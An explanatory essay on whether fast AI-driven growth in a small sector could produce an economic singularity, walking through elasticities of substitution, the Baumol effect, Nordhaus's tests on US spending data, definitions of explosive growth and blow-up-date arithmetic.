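# Whether AI-driven growth in a small sector can become an economic singularity

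## Sectors, factors and the elasticity of substitution

An economic singularity is a hypothetical state in which economic growth accelerates without bound. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises work by the economist Charles Jones. Some economists think artificial intelligence (AI) could break this pattern. Once machines can replace human labour easily enough, they argue, output can be invested in more machines, which raise output further, and the growth rate rises, even if this begins in a small part of the economy. Others expect the fast-growing sector to shrink as a share of the economy, because its products become so cheap that people spend little on them,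 and overall growth remains limited by the sectors that improve slowly.

The two camps use the same few tools from growth theory, and much of their disagreement is about the size of the elasticity of substitution.

### Output, factors and shares

Output is the value, adjusted for inflation, of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. Economists group the inputs into factors of production. Labour is human work. Capital is anything people have made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and software. Information capital is computers, software and other capital whose productivity rises fast. A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives the output Y an economy gets from K units of capital and L units of labour.

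All output becomes somebody's income. The capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to workers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that these shares averaged 0.35 and 0.65 in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

A factor's share of income also measures how much output responds to that factor. Under competition, firms rent machines until one more would bring in only what it costs, so the rent on a machine equals its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. Capital's share of income is that rent times the number of machines, divided by total output. This share is also the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. With a capital share of 0.35, for example, 1% more capital produces 0.35% more output. The equality depends on competition, because where firms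 have market power, some of what statisticians count as capital income is monopoly profit.

### Why growth is a weighted average

Suppose an economy makes computing and everything else. To find its growth over a year, value the change in each sector's output at current prices, add the two changes, and divide by total output. Each sector's growth rate then enters in proportion to its share:

growth of output = (share of sector 1 × growth of sector 1) + (share of sector 2 × growth of sector 2)

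A sector that makes up 1% of output and grows by 50% a year contributes 0.01 × 50%, or half a percentage point, to economic growth. If the other 99% of the economy grows by 2%, the whole economy grows by 2.48%. For comparison, software is about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist.

That calculation covers a single year, and what happens afterwards depends on prices. If computing's price relative to everything else stayed constant, its share of output would rise with its quantity, reaching 32% after ten years, when the whole economy would be growing by more than 17% a year. If its relative price fell as fast as its relative quantity rose, its share would stay at 1% and its contribution at half a percentage point indefinitely. If the price fell faster still, the contribution would shrink. We therefore can't infer much from a sector's growth rate without knowing how its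 share of output will change.

The same arithmetic works for factors. Output growth equals the capital share times the growth of effective capital, plus the labour share times the growth of effective labour. Effective quantities are adjusted for technical change. With capital-augmenting progress, for example, a computer that is twice as good counts as two. If effective capital grows by 10% while effective labour stays constant, output grows by 3.5% when the capital share is 0.35, and by 8% when it is 0.8.

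### The elasticity of substitution

Whether something's share rises or falls as it becomes abundant depends on how readily buyers switch to it. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) define the elasticity of substitution using a buyer with a fixed budget. If the price of one thing falls by 1% relative to another, and the buyer responds by buying σ% more of the first relative to the second, then the elasticity of substitution between them is σ.

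If a relative price halves and the elasticity is 2, the relative quantity rises fourfold, so relative spending doubles. With an elasticity of 1, the quantity doubles and spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the quantity rises by only 41%, and spending falls by 29%. Two things are gross substitutes when their elasticity is above one, and the one that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending. When the elasticity is below one, they are gross complements, and that share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example of a poor substitute for other goods, since people spent more of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods were good substitutes for handmade ones, and people spent more of their income on them as they became plentiful. Left and right shoes are an extreme case of complements, with an elasticity of zero.

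To turn this into a model of a whole economy, economists usually assume that the elasticity stays the same whatever the quantities. The result is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is capital-augmenting technology and B is labour-augmenting technology, so AK and BL are effective capital and effective labour. The exponent ρ is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one. When σ equals one, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a), in which capital's share equals the constant a no matter how much capital there is. The early growth models used Cobb–Douglas. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence, economists moved to CES because Cobb–Douglas rules out by construction any technical change that benefits capital at labour's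 expense, which is the effect one wants to study in automation.

In the CES function, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share equals (AK/BL)^ρ. If capital per worker rises tenfold and technology does not change, this ratio is multiplied by 10^ρ. The table starts from a capital share of 35%.

| Factor elasticity (σ) | ρ | Capital's share after a tenfold rise in capital per worker | Output per worker, as a multiple of its start |
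|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 23% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 35% | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 63% | 3.1 |

In every row, owners have ten times as many machines to rent out, but each machine earns a lower rent because machines are no longer scarce. When the elasticity is below one, the fall in rent outweighs the increase in machines. The top row, with an elasticity of 0.5, is also close to a ceiling. Even infinite capital would raise output per worker to only 1.54 times its starting level, because labour has become the constraint. Output per worker has no such ceiling when the elasticity is one or higher.

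A constant elasticity is a simplifying assumption. Trammell and Korinek point out that the true value may differ between an economy short of capital and one short of labour, and may change over time for other reasons. An estimate from past data is therefore a weaker guide to an economy full of capable machines than assuming a constant elasticity would imply.

### Goods, factors and tasks

The same function works just as well if K and L stand for two consumer goods and Y for the satisfaction a household gets from them. Trammell and Korinek compare the consumer to a factory that turns goods into utility. This is elegant, and it is also where most of the confusion in the debate begins, because people carry a number from one use of the formula over to another. There are at least three elasticities to keep apart:

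- The goods elasticity, between consumer goods, governs whether households spend more or less of their budget on computing as computing gets cheaper.
- The factor elasticity, between capital and labour, governs whether the owners of machines receive more or less of total income as machines multiply.
- The task elasticity, between the tasks that make up production, governs whether plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

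A parcel company has to sort parcels and deliver them. No amount of sorting replaces a delivery, so the task elasticity is close to zero. If machines can fully replace human sorters but cannot deliver, more capital does little for the company, and its factor elasticity is low too. Once driverless vans are available, capital can do both tasks, and the factor elasticity becomes very high. The task elasticity does not change, because the company still needs one delivery for every parcel it sorts.

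In Jones and Tonetti's model of the US economy, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, at an assumed 0.3. If the set of automated tasks never changed, extra capital could only be used for tasks that machines already do, and the factor elasticity would equal the task elasticity. The factor elasticity is higher because firms can also use extra capital to automate more tasks. Any estimate of the factor elasticity is therefore an upper limit for the task elasticity, and it is an error to quote one as the other.

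A task elasticity below one can even go together with a rising capital share. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, machines do a fraction β of all tasks, and the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is

[β/(1 − β)]^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

with ρ now standing for the task elasticity. Put that elasticity at 0.5, so that ρ is −1. If β goes from one half to three fifths, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.25. Capital per worker would have to grow 2.25-fold to cancel the gain. Automation of new tasks pushes capital's share up, more capital on the old tasks pushes it down, and the model alone does not determine the winner. (The chapter also shows how easily the terms blur: its authors treat the same items as goods in one place and tasks in another, and announce that they will go back and forth.)

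Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private-business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, while computing power grew rapidly. They take the fall as a sign of an elasticity below one. That seems a fair reading of the years since 2000, but a constant elasticity below one cannot by itself explain the earlier rise, which could have come from the spread of computers to new tasks.

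Some models use a narrower factor elasticity. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models labour markets in developing countries and separates AI from other capital. Its results depend on the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and workers in formal jobs. Cheaper AI leads firms to replace these workers if the elasticity is above one, and to demand more of them if it is below one. Most published estimates are for capital in general, and AI may well differ from machinery and vehicles.

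### The Baumol effect

When the goods elasticity is below one, slow-improving sectors take a growing share of spending. This is called the Baumol effect. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of work rises steadily, and a stagnant one, where it does not. Its example of stagnant work was a horn quintet. A half-hour piece takes five players half an hour, and listeners don't want it played faster. Both sectors hire from the same pool of workers, so they must pay similar wages. As wages rise with productivity in the progressive sector, the price of a quintet performance rises without limit relative to the price of manufactured goods.

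Baumol then asked what would happen if people kept consuming the two products in a fixed proportion, which amounts to a goods elasticity of zero. Workers would have to move steadily into the stagnant sector. If each sector starts with half the workforce and productivity in the progressive one grows at a rate r, the whole economy grows at r/(1 + e^(rt)) after t years. With r at 10%, growth starts at 5%, falls to 1.2% after twenty years, and eventually approaches zero.

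Fixed proportions are an extreme case. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) gives a rule for any constant goods elasticity σ: the ratio of spending on the fast sector to spending on the slow one changes each year by (σ − 1) times the gap between their rates of productivity growth. His two sectors are information and handicrafts. If productivity grows by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts, with spending initially split equally and a fixed workforce, consumption at first grows by 5.5% a year. With a goods elasticity of 0.5, the spending ratio shrinks by 4.5% a year. After twenty years, information has 29% of spending and consumption grows by 3.6% a year; after fifty years, the figures are about 10% and 1.9%. Consumption keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards the 1% rate of handicrafts, even though productivity in information still grows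 by 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, consumption growth would instead rise towards 10%.

*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2006) documents this pattern in US industries from 1948 to 2001. Stagnant sectors had rising relative prices, and their growing weight lowered overall productivity growth. Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

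### Simon's forecast and Nordhaus's reply

The question of how very capable computers would affect growth is about sixty years old. The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon addressed it in *The Shape of Automation* in 1965. Nordhaus quotes his view that "computers will be able to do anything a man can do" alongside his forecast of "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". The economist Robert Heilbroner, in a review excerpted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), interpreted Simon as assuming growth of 3% a year, which is fast but not unprecedented.

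Simon reasoned that a technique that lowers costs must raise wages, interest rates or both. Because people can always build more machines, he expected interest rates to stay roughly where they were and nearly all of the gain to go to workers. He also expected capital's share of income to stay about constant, which Nordhaus considers a mistake. The share is constant in the special case where the factor elasticity is one (the middle row of the table above), and there is little reason to expect that case if computers can do any human job. With a factor elasticity above one, capital's share climbs towards 100%, and in Nordhaus's model the growth rate then rises without limit.

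So the two men agreed about what machines might one day do but disagreed about what would follow for growth. Any claim that AI will set off a singularity from a small sector still depends on the questions that divided them. As the fast-improving sector's output gets cheaper, does the sector's share of spending and income grow or shrink? If it grows, is that enough to make the growth rate of the whole economy rise without bound?

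## Deciding which kind of singularity is claimed

People who predict an economic singularity predict different things. Nordhaus alone uses the word for growth that rises without bound, for growth above 20% a year, and for a world in which people "make no difference to economic performance". An economy can meet one of these definitions without meeting another, so anyone judging a claim needs to know which one it uses.

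### Faster, accelerating and infinite growth

The mildest claim is that growth moves to a higher rate and stays there. Trammell and Korinek give the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it raised world growth from near zero to somewhat more than 2% a year. Growth also moves to a higher, steady rate in their simplest model of advanced AI, in which machines can do everything workers do and the productivity of each machine stays constant. A jump from 2% to 10% would mean that output doubles every seven years instead of every 35. That would transform the world, but it would not be a singularity, because growth would stop accelerating once it reached the new rate.

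A stronger claim is that the growth rate keeps rising, which economists call superexponential growth. Even then, the growth rate need not rise without limit. It could rise every year from 2% towards 5% and never exceed 5%.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate eventually exceeds any given level, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes Robert Solow's joke about this difference, that a quantity may eventually exceed every bound without doing so "before Christmas".

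Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do all the work. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the number of machines and A is the amount each one produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output in new machines, and A improves at a rate g, output grows at g + sA, ignoring wear and tear. If s is 20%, g is 2% and A starts at 0.25, growth starts at 7% a year and reaches 12% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and 22% after 70 years. Growth keeps rising forever, but output is finite at every date. A Type II explosion needs stronger feedback, in which a larger economy also makes A improve faster. Aghion and colleagues get this result when machines take over research completely.

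Writers on the singularity often don't say which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues interpret the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to around 2045, as predicting Type I. Nordhaus's model of production also gives Type I, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially while output stays finite. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that output becomes unbounded by a finite date, which is Type II, and compares this result to Nordhaus's. The comparison is fair in that both results involve runaway growth, but they are of different types.

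### Thresholds and the role of people

Nobody can observe whether a growth rate will rise forever, so some authors choose a threshold instead. Nordhaus dates the singularity to the time when growth crosses 20% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year for the whole world. A single year of rapid growth could be a recovery from a slump, so the definition in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, requires a multiple of the past century's rate for at least a decade. The economist Matt Clancy, one of the debaters, gave this a 10% to 20% chance once AI is in use throughout the economy, while the other debater gave it 65%. In AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Clancy notes that ten years of growth at 20% would bring about as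 much progress as 90 years at 2%.

A threshold is easy to check, but crossing it does not show whether growth will keep accelerating. Growth passes Nordhaus's test even if it jumps to 25% and then stays there.

The loosest definition does not depend on growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a technological singularity as a state in which the economy and civilisation no longer need human input. They expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20–30% a year. Other forecasts of full automation put growth below 20%. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's baseline scenario has machines taking over all work within 20 years, while growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year and stays there. That scenario meets Growiec and Prettner's definition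 of a singularity but none of the others.

### Working out the blow-up date

One equation covers slowing growth, steady growth and Type II explosions. Let X be output, or any other quantity that feeds its own growth, and suppose that the amount added to X per year is

dX/dt = c × X^(1+v)

where c is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, g = c × X^v. The number v therefore measures how the growth rate responds to size. If v is negative, growth slows as X gets larger. If v is zero, the growth rate is always c. If v is positive, a larger X grows faster, which makes it larger still.

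To find out where this leads, consider X^(−v) in place of X. By the chain rule, its rate of change is −v × X^(−v−1) × dX/dt, and substituting the equation above reduces this to −vc, a constant. When v is positive, X^(−v) therefore falls in a straight line from its starting value, X₀^(−v), and reaches zero after

t* = 1 / (v × c × X₀^v) = 1 / (v × g₀)

years, where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. X is infinite at that moment, because X^(−v) can only reach zero if X goes to infinity. This is the blow-up date, and growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. The table shows four economies that all start with growth of 2% a year. Each cell gives output as a multiple of its starting level, followed by the growth rate at that time.

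| v | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 99 years | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 times, 1.3% | 3.6 times, 1.1% | 4.0 times, 1.0% | Never |
| 0 | 2.7 times, 2% | 6.0 times, 2% | 7.2 times, 2% | Never |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times, 2.2% | 7.3 times, 2.4% | 9.1 times, 2.5% | Year 500 |
| 0.5 | 4 times, 4% | 100 times, 20% | 10,000 times, 200% | Year 100 |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart. After a century, an economy with v at 0.1 is growing only half a percentage point faster than one that will never reach a singularity. A long record of nearly steady growth is therefore weak evidence about whether v is zero or slightly positive. In the bottom row, growth takes 90 years to reach Nordhaus's threshold, and output becomes infinite ten years later.

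The time remaining is always 1/(v × the current growth rate), so the formula works from any starting point. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI software that improves itself. If v is 0.39 and software quality grows at 0.154 a month, a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months. The paper offers these numbers only as an illustration, and the date depends heavily on v. Halving v doubles the wait. The paper also shows that if v might be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait is infinite, even though a blow-up is certain whenever v is positive.

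The equation also excludes Type I explosions, since growth either has a ceiling (v at or below zero) or reaches infinity at a finite date (v above zero). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this follows from using a power of X. If dX/dt is X × log X instead, the growth rate rises without bound, but there is no blow-up date. Ord also gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which remains finite at every date if the pattern continues. Even a rapidly rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a Type II explosion is under way.

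### What an infinite result is good for

Infinite output is physically impossible because production takes energy and materials, and only a finite amount of either is within reach by any given date. Nordhaus responds to worries about resources by arguing that production can come to use far fewer resources per unit of output. For example, a desktop computer needs about ten trillion times less power for each operation per second than ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. This is a good answer to someone who thinks growth must stop soon, but infinite output from finite energy would still require the energy per unit of output to fall to zero.

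Delays can also rule out a blow-up. Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit of output, and in which each generation invests in labour, capital, skills and technology. Output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764, but it is still finite after any finite number of rounds. The equation above has a blow-up date only because it treats each improvement as taking effect instantly. Ord proves that a blow-up requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, the total is four years. If every round takes at least a week, there is no blow-up, however much each round achieves.

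The equation can still be useful. Physics also rules out exponential growth forever, as Trammell and Korinek point out, yet economists assume steady growth in their models all the time. Either curve can describe an economy well for a while. A forecast depends on how large the economy gets before a limit takes hold. In the bottom row of the table, growth never exceeds 4% if the limit takes hold when output has risen fourfold, but reaches 20% if it takes hold at a hundredfold. The limit also may not stop growth altogether. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a fixed supply of land turns accelerating growth into steady growth at a higher rate.

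The date when a growth model reaches infinity is best treated as a deadline by which one of its assumptions must fail. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The fit failed long before that date, as population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, according to Roodman. Roodman's model, fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. It describes past acceleration well, but growth since 1990 has been slower than it would predict from earlier history. The shortfall may be temporary, or this model may also be failing early.

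### How the measure of output matters

A singularity in software quality or computing power is not by itself a singularity in the economy, because a change that is infinite on one scale can be unremarkable on another. Ord notes that if a machine's reliability reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, though the machine has only stopped making mistakes.

The usual measure for the economy is real gross domestic product (GDP), which is output adjusted for inflation. The United States uses a chain-weighted version, in which statisticians calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring years using both years' prices, then link the results. A product that gets cheaper therefore loses weight, unless its quantity rises fast enough to offset the fall in price.

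Suppose AI services are 1% of spending and their quantity doubles every year, while their price falls just fast enough to keep their share at 1%. Everything else grows by 2% a year. Chain-weighted output then grows by about 2.7% a year for as long as this continues. If statisticians valued the same goods at first-year prices, they would report growth of 24% in the sixth year and 90% in the eleventh. Growth would pass Nordhaus's threshold at first-year prices but stay far below it on the chain-weighted measure. The chain-weighted figure better measures what the extra output is worth, because by the eleventh year buyers pay only about a thousandth of the original price for another unit.

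AI is already a small sector growing very fast. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that AI computation in the United States produced about $250 billion of value in 2025, after subtracting inputs such as electricity and human labour. That was less than 1% of the economy. This value had grown by 145% in a year in current dollars, and by about 2,600% after adjusting for quality. The adjusted rate is higher because the price of AI output of a given quality was falling by 94% a year.

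Little of this appears in headline GDP. Official statistics adjust less aggressively for quality, and much of what AI produces is an intermediate input, which GDP counts only through the final product it helps make. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They regard this as an upper bound because a higher benchmark score may not be worth proportionally more to a user.

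Chain-weighted GDP misses the gain from a new product's first appearance, because the product has no price in the year before its launch. If AI mostly brings new products, GDP could understate the change. That is a reason to look at other evidence alongside GDP, but not to substitute the AI sector's growth rate for the economy's.

### A table for judging claims

The last column gives a path that meets the definition in its row but fails another one.

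| What the claim means | What its author has to show | A path that meets it but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| Higher but constant growth (not a singularity) | Growth settles at a new, higher rate | Growth goes from 2% to 4% and stays there, so it does not keep rising |
| Rising growth rate | The rate keeps rising, and the cause is still at work | Growth climbs towards 5% but never passes it, so it has a bound |
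| Growth rate without bound (Type I) | No bottleneck puts a ceiling on the growth rate | Growth goes from 7% to 12% to 22% and onwards, but output is finite at every date |
| Infinite output at a finite date (Type II) | Feedback is strong enough for a blow-up, and delays shrink towards zero | With v at 0.5, output is infinite in year 100, but growth in year 50 is 4%, far below 20% |
| Growth above 20% a year | A stated measure of output grows this fast for a stated number of years | Growth jumps to 25% and stays there, so it has a bound |
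| People no longer needed | Output would not fall if people stopped working | Machines do all the work and growth stays at 18%, below the 20% threshold |

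## Checking whether spending shifts towards what AI makes cheap

The simplest way for a small sector to speed up the whole economy is for people to respond to cheaper AI products by spending a larger share of their income on them. The fast-improving sector then makes up more of the economy, and average growth rises. Nordhaus calls this growth euphoria, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. It requires a goods elasticity above one, and it happens faster the higher the elasticity is.

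### How fast budgets shift

Suppose workers can make either of two goods, and output per worker grows at a rate h₁ in the first industry and h₂ in the second. Both industries pay the same wage, so the price of each good, relative to wages, falls at the rate of its own productivity growth. The first good therefore gets cheaper relative to the second at the rate h₁ − h₂. If the goods elasticity is σ, buyers respond by raising the relative quantity at the rate σ(h₁ − h₂). Spending is price times quantity, so the spending ratio grows at the sum of the two rates, with the price change counted as negative:

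growth of (spending on good 1 / spending on good 2) = σ(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

Nordhaus applies this to computers, which made up about 2.0% of spending in 2000 and whose relative price was falling by about 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, the spending ratio grows by 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5% a year, so the share of computers reaches about 2.6% after a decade, which is close to what happened.

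The shift is also very slow. Computers reach half of all spending when the ratio of computer spending to all other spending rises from 2/98 to 1, a 49-fold increase. At 2.5% a year, this takes ln(49)/0.025, or about 156 years. With the same 10-point gap in productivity growth, it would take about 39 years at an elasticity of 2 and about 1,300 years at 1.03.

### The ceiling on growth

Consumption growth in this model is an average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by spending shares, so it can rise towards h₁ but never past it. In Nordhaus's example, consumption grows by 1.20% a year at the start and by 1.26% ten years later, which fits a slow sector growing at 1% and a fast one at 11%. If nothing else changes, growth passes 2% after 68 years, reaches 6% after 156 years, and then keeps rising towards 11%.

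The bound exists because households consume what the fast sector makes, and consumption does not feed back into production. For growth without limit, either the fast sector's output must feed back into production or the sector's own growth must keep accelerating. Nordhaus finds a singularity only on the production side because that is where the feedback occurs.

The ceiling on growth can still be very high. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the price of AI output of a given quality fell by 94% in a year. If a sector's productivity kept improving that fast while the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year, total growth would reach 20% a year once the sector made up about 6% of spending. Shifts in spending could therefore, in principle, raise growth above Nordhaus's threshold without producing a singularity in the stricter sense.

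### What American consumers did

Nordhaus looked for growth euphoria in US consumer spending since 1929, which official statistics divide into 89 categories, such as owner-occupied housing and food provided on the farm. For several periods, he regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price, both in logarithms. A positive coefficient means that categories with rising prices took a growing share, as Baumol would expect. If all goods had the same elasticity and only prices affected spending shares, the coefficient would equal 1 − σ. The last column below lists the elasticity each coefficient implies under those assumptions.

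| Period | Coefficient | Statistically distinguishable from zero? | Implied goods elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | No | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | No | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | No | 1.17 |
| All periods pooled | 0.19 | Yes | 0.81 |

Nordhaus concludes that changes in spending shares have pushed weakly towards stagnation, lowering consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The pooled result seems to depend heavily on the 1950s and 1960s, and the early periods cover only about 50 categories because many series start later. Since 1969 the coefficient has been close to zero or slightly negative. The table is therefore good evidence against a broad shift towards whatever gets cheaper, but poor evidence that the elasticity is below one today.

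An average over all categories can also hide an exception. Nordhaus concedes that a single sector with rapidly falling prices could take over the whole budget. He looked separately at six information categories, whose combined share of spending rose in every period as their prices fell. (The share of business income going to computers, by contrast, has fallen since 2000.) The group is mixed, as four of the six categories show. The figures are average annual changes for 1990–2012, and the last column again assumes that only prices mattered.

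| Category | Relative price | Share of spending | Implied goods elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet services | −5.4% | +24.7% | 5.6 |
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% | 1.2 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.8 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

Information equipment behaves much like the computers in Nordhaus's example. The first and last rows make no sense as responses to price. Households were connecting to the internet for the first time, and they stopped buying separate cameras because their phones had one.

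### Richer people buy different things

Prices are not the only reason why budgets change. People who get richer spend a smaller part of their income on food even if no price moves. Economists call this an income effect, and it adds a second term to the rule for the spending ratio:

growth of spending ratio = (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂) + (η₁ − η₂) × growth of real consumption

A good's spending elasticity, η, is the percentage by which purchases of it rise when a household's total spending rises by 1% and prices stay constant. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) uses surveys of US households between 1999 and 2010 to estimate η at 0.37 for food at home, 0.83 for manufactures and 1.20 for services. If consumption grows by 2% a year and prices don't change, spending on services therefore grows faster than spending on manufactures by (1.20 − 0.83)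 × 2%, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. In data for 39 countries since the Second World War, income effects account for over 73% of the movement of workers between sectors that the paper's model predicts.

This matters for Nordhaus's regression, which assumes that income effects are unrelated to price changes. Services became more expensive while people were getting richer and wanted more of them, so a regression on prices alone would attribute some of the income effect to prices and underestimate the goods elasticity. But Comin and colleagues control for income and still find a goods elasticity between food, manufactures and services of 0.26 for US households and 0.57 across countries, so these broad categories are complements.

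If people want more of what AI can't provide as they get richer, AI-driven growth will itself shift spending away from AI products. Nobody can be sure which products richer people will want more of, because the same good can be a luxury at one income level and a necessity at another. Comin and colleagues find that manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania in 2000, with a spending elasticity of 1.15, and a necessity in the Netherlands, at 0.95.

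Services make up about four fifths of the US economy, so shifts within them now matter more than the shift from factories to services. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) divides services by productivity growth. Productivity in fast services, such as telecommunications, air transport and wholesale trade, grew by an average of 2.35% a year after the Second World War, compared with 0.33% in slow services, such as hospitals, schools and restaurants. In the paper's model, goods and services are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.27, but fast and slow services are weak substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.03. Slow services are also luxuries, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on them as they get richer.

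Duernecker and colleagues also measured how much structural change has slowed productivity growth, by calculating how productivity would have grown if each industry had kept its share of the economy from around 1950. Structural change lowered the growth of output per unit of labour by 0.16 percentage points a year between 1949 and 2019. For total factor productivity, the part of growth that more capital and labour do not explain, the loss was 0.24 points. It peaked at 0.48 points in the 1980s and fell to 0.13 in the 2010s. They expect the future loss to be smaller than the past one, because the goods sector has little share of the economy left to lose and because buyers will switch away from slow services that become too expensive. They prove that if the two kinds of service are substitutes, slow services can't take over the economy unless their productivity grows fast enough, however strongly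 rising incomes favour them.

That is a good argument against Baumol's most pessimistic scenario, but much weaker support for extreme optimism. AI products compete largely with services, so 1.03 is arguably the most relevant of these estimates. At that elasticity, a sector would take 1,300 years to grow from 2% of spending to half.

### Spending on AI itself

Direct evidence on AI comes mostly from businesses, so it is only a rough guide to what households will do. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies a marketplace where firms buy tokens, the fragments of text that language model vendors charge for. Good models cost more and attract more users, so simply comparing prices and sales across models would be misleading. The paper therefore compares companies that host the same open-source model at different prices. A 1% price cut raised a host's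 sales by about 1.1%.

Some of those sales came from rival hosts. When prices fall across the whole market, hosts can't gain customers from each other this way, so total demand must respond less to price than a single host's sales do. Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens do not raise total spending in the short run. They leave open whether this holds over years, since firms take time to find uses for a new technology. By one estimate they cite, business spending on access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

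Even if AI's share of spending is rising, the rise may slow. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the share rises throughout the phase in which AI replaces labour, but in the paper's simulation it rises more and more slowly.

### Quality, free goods and new goods

Estimating elasticity requires a price index, and for AI the estimate depends on the choice of index. Demirer and colleagues find that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, because buyers kept moving to better models. They also find that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of a thousand in two years, or 97% a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices in the cheapest tier of models halve every 1.1 years, or fall 47% a year.

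Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year relative to spending on everything else. The implied elasticity is 2.1 if AI prices fell by 47% and 1.2 if they fell by 97%. Both are above one because spending rose while the price fell. So if a product clearly got cheaper, the change in its share of spending shows whether the elasticity is above or below one, though the estimate of its size still depends on the price index.

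The sign is less reliable for products whose quality improvements are missing from the statistics. Duernecker and colleagues give the example of expensive restaurants replacing cheap ones. If the statistics count the extra cooks and waiters but not the better meals, productivity appears to fall and the price appears to rise. Restaurants would then look like a stagnant sector with a growing share of spending, even if a meal of a given quality was getting cheaper.

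Nordhaus argues that such errors are too small to hide a boom. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5% of GDP, so if statistics understated their productivity growth by as much as 10 points a year, overall growth would be too low by 0.25 points. (His draft prints 0.025, a misplaced decimal point.) An error of that size is far from a singularity, but more than twice the 0.1 points by which he finds changing shares slowed growth.

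Free goods have no share of spending. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, spending on tutoring falls, and the check shows weak demand however many people use the tutor. Similarly, photographic equipment's share of spending fell quickly while the number of photos people took rose 20-fold, according to an estimate by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, quoted by Nordhaus. He puts the value of the extra photos at roughly $25 billion a year in 2015. Most of that value matters for claims about living standards, though not for claims about GDP.

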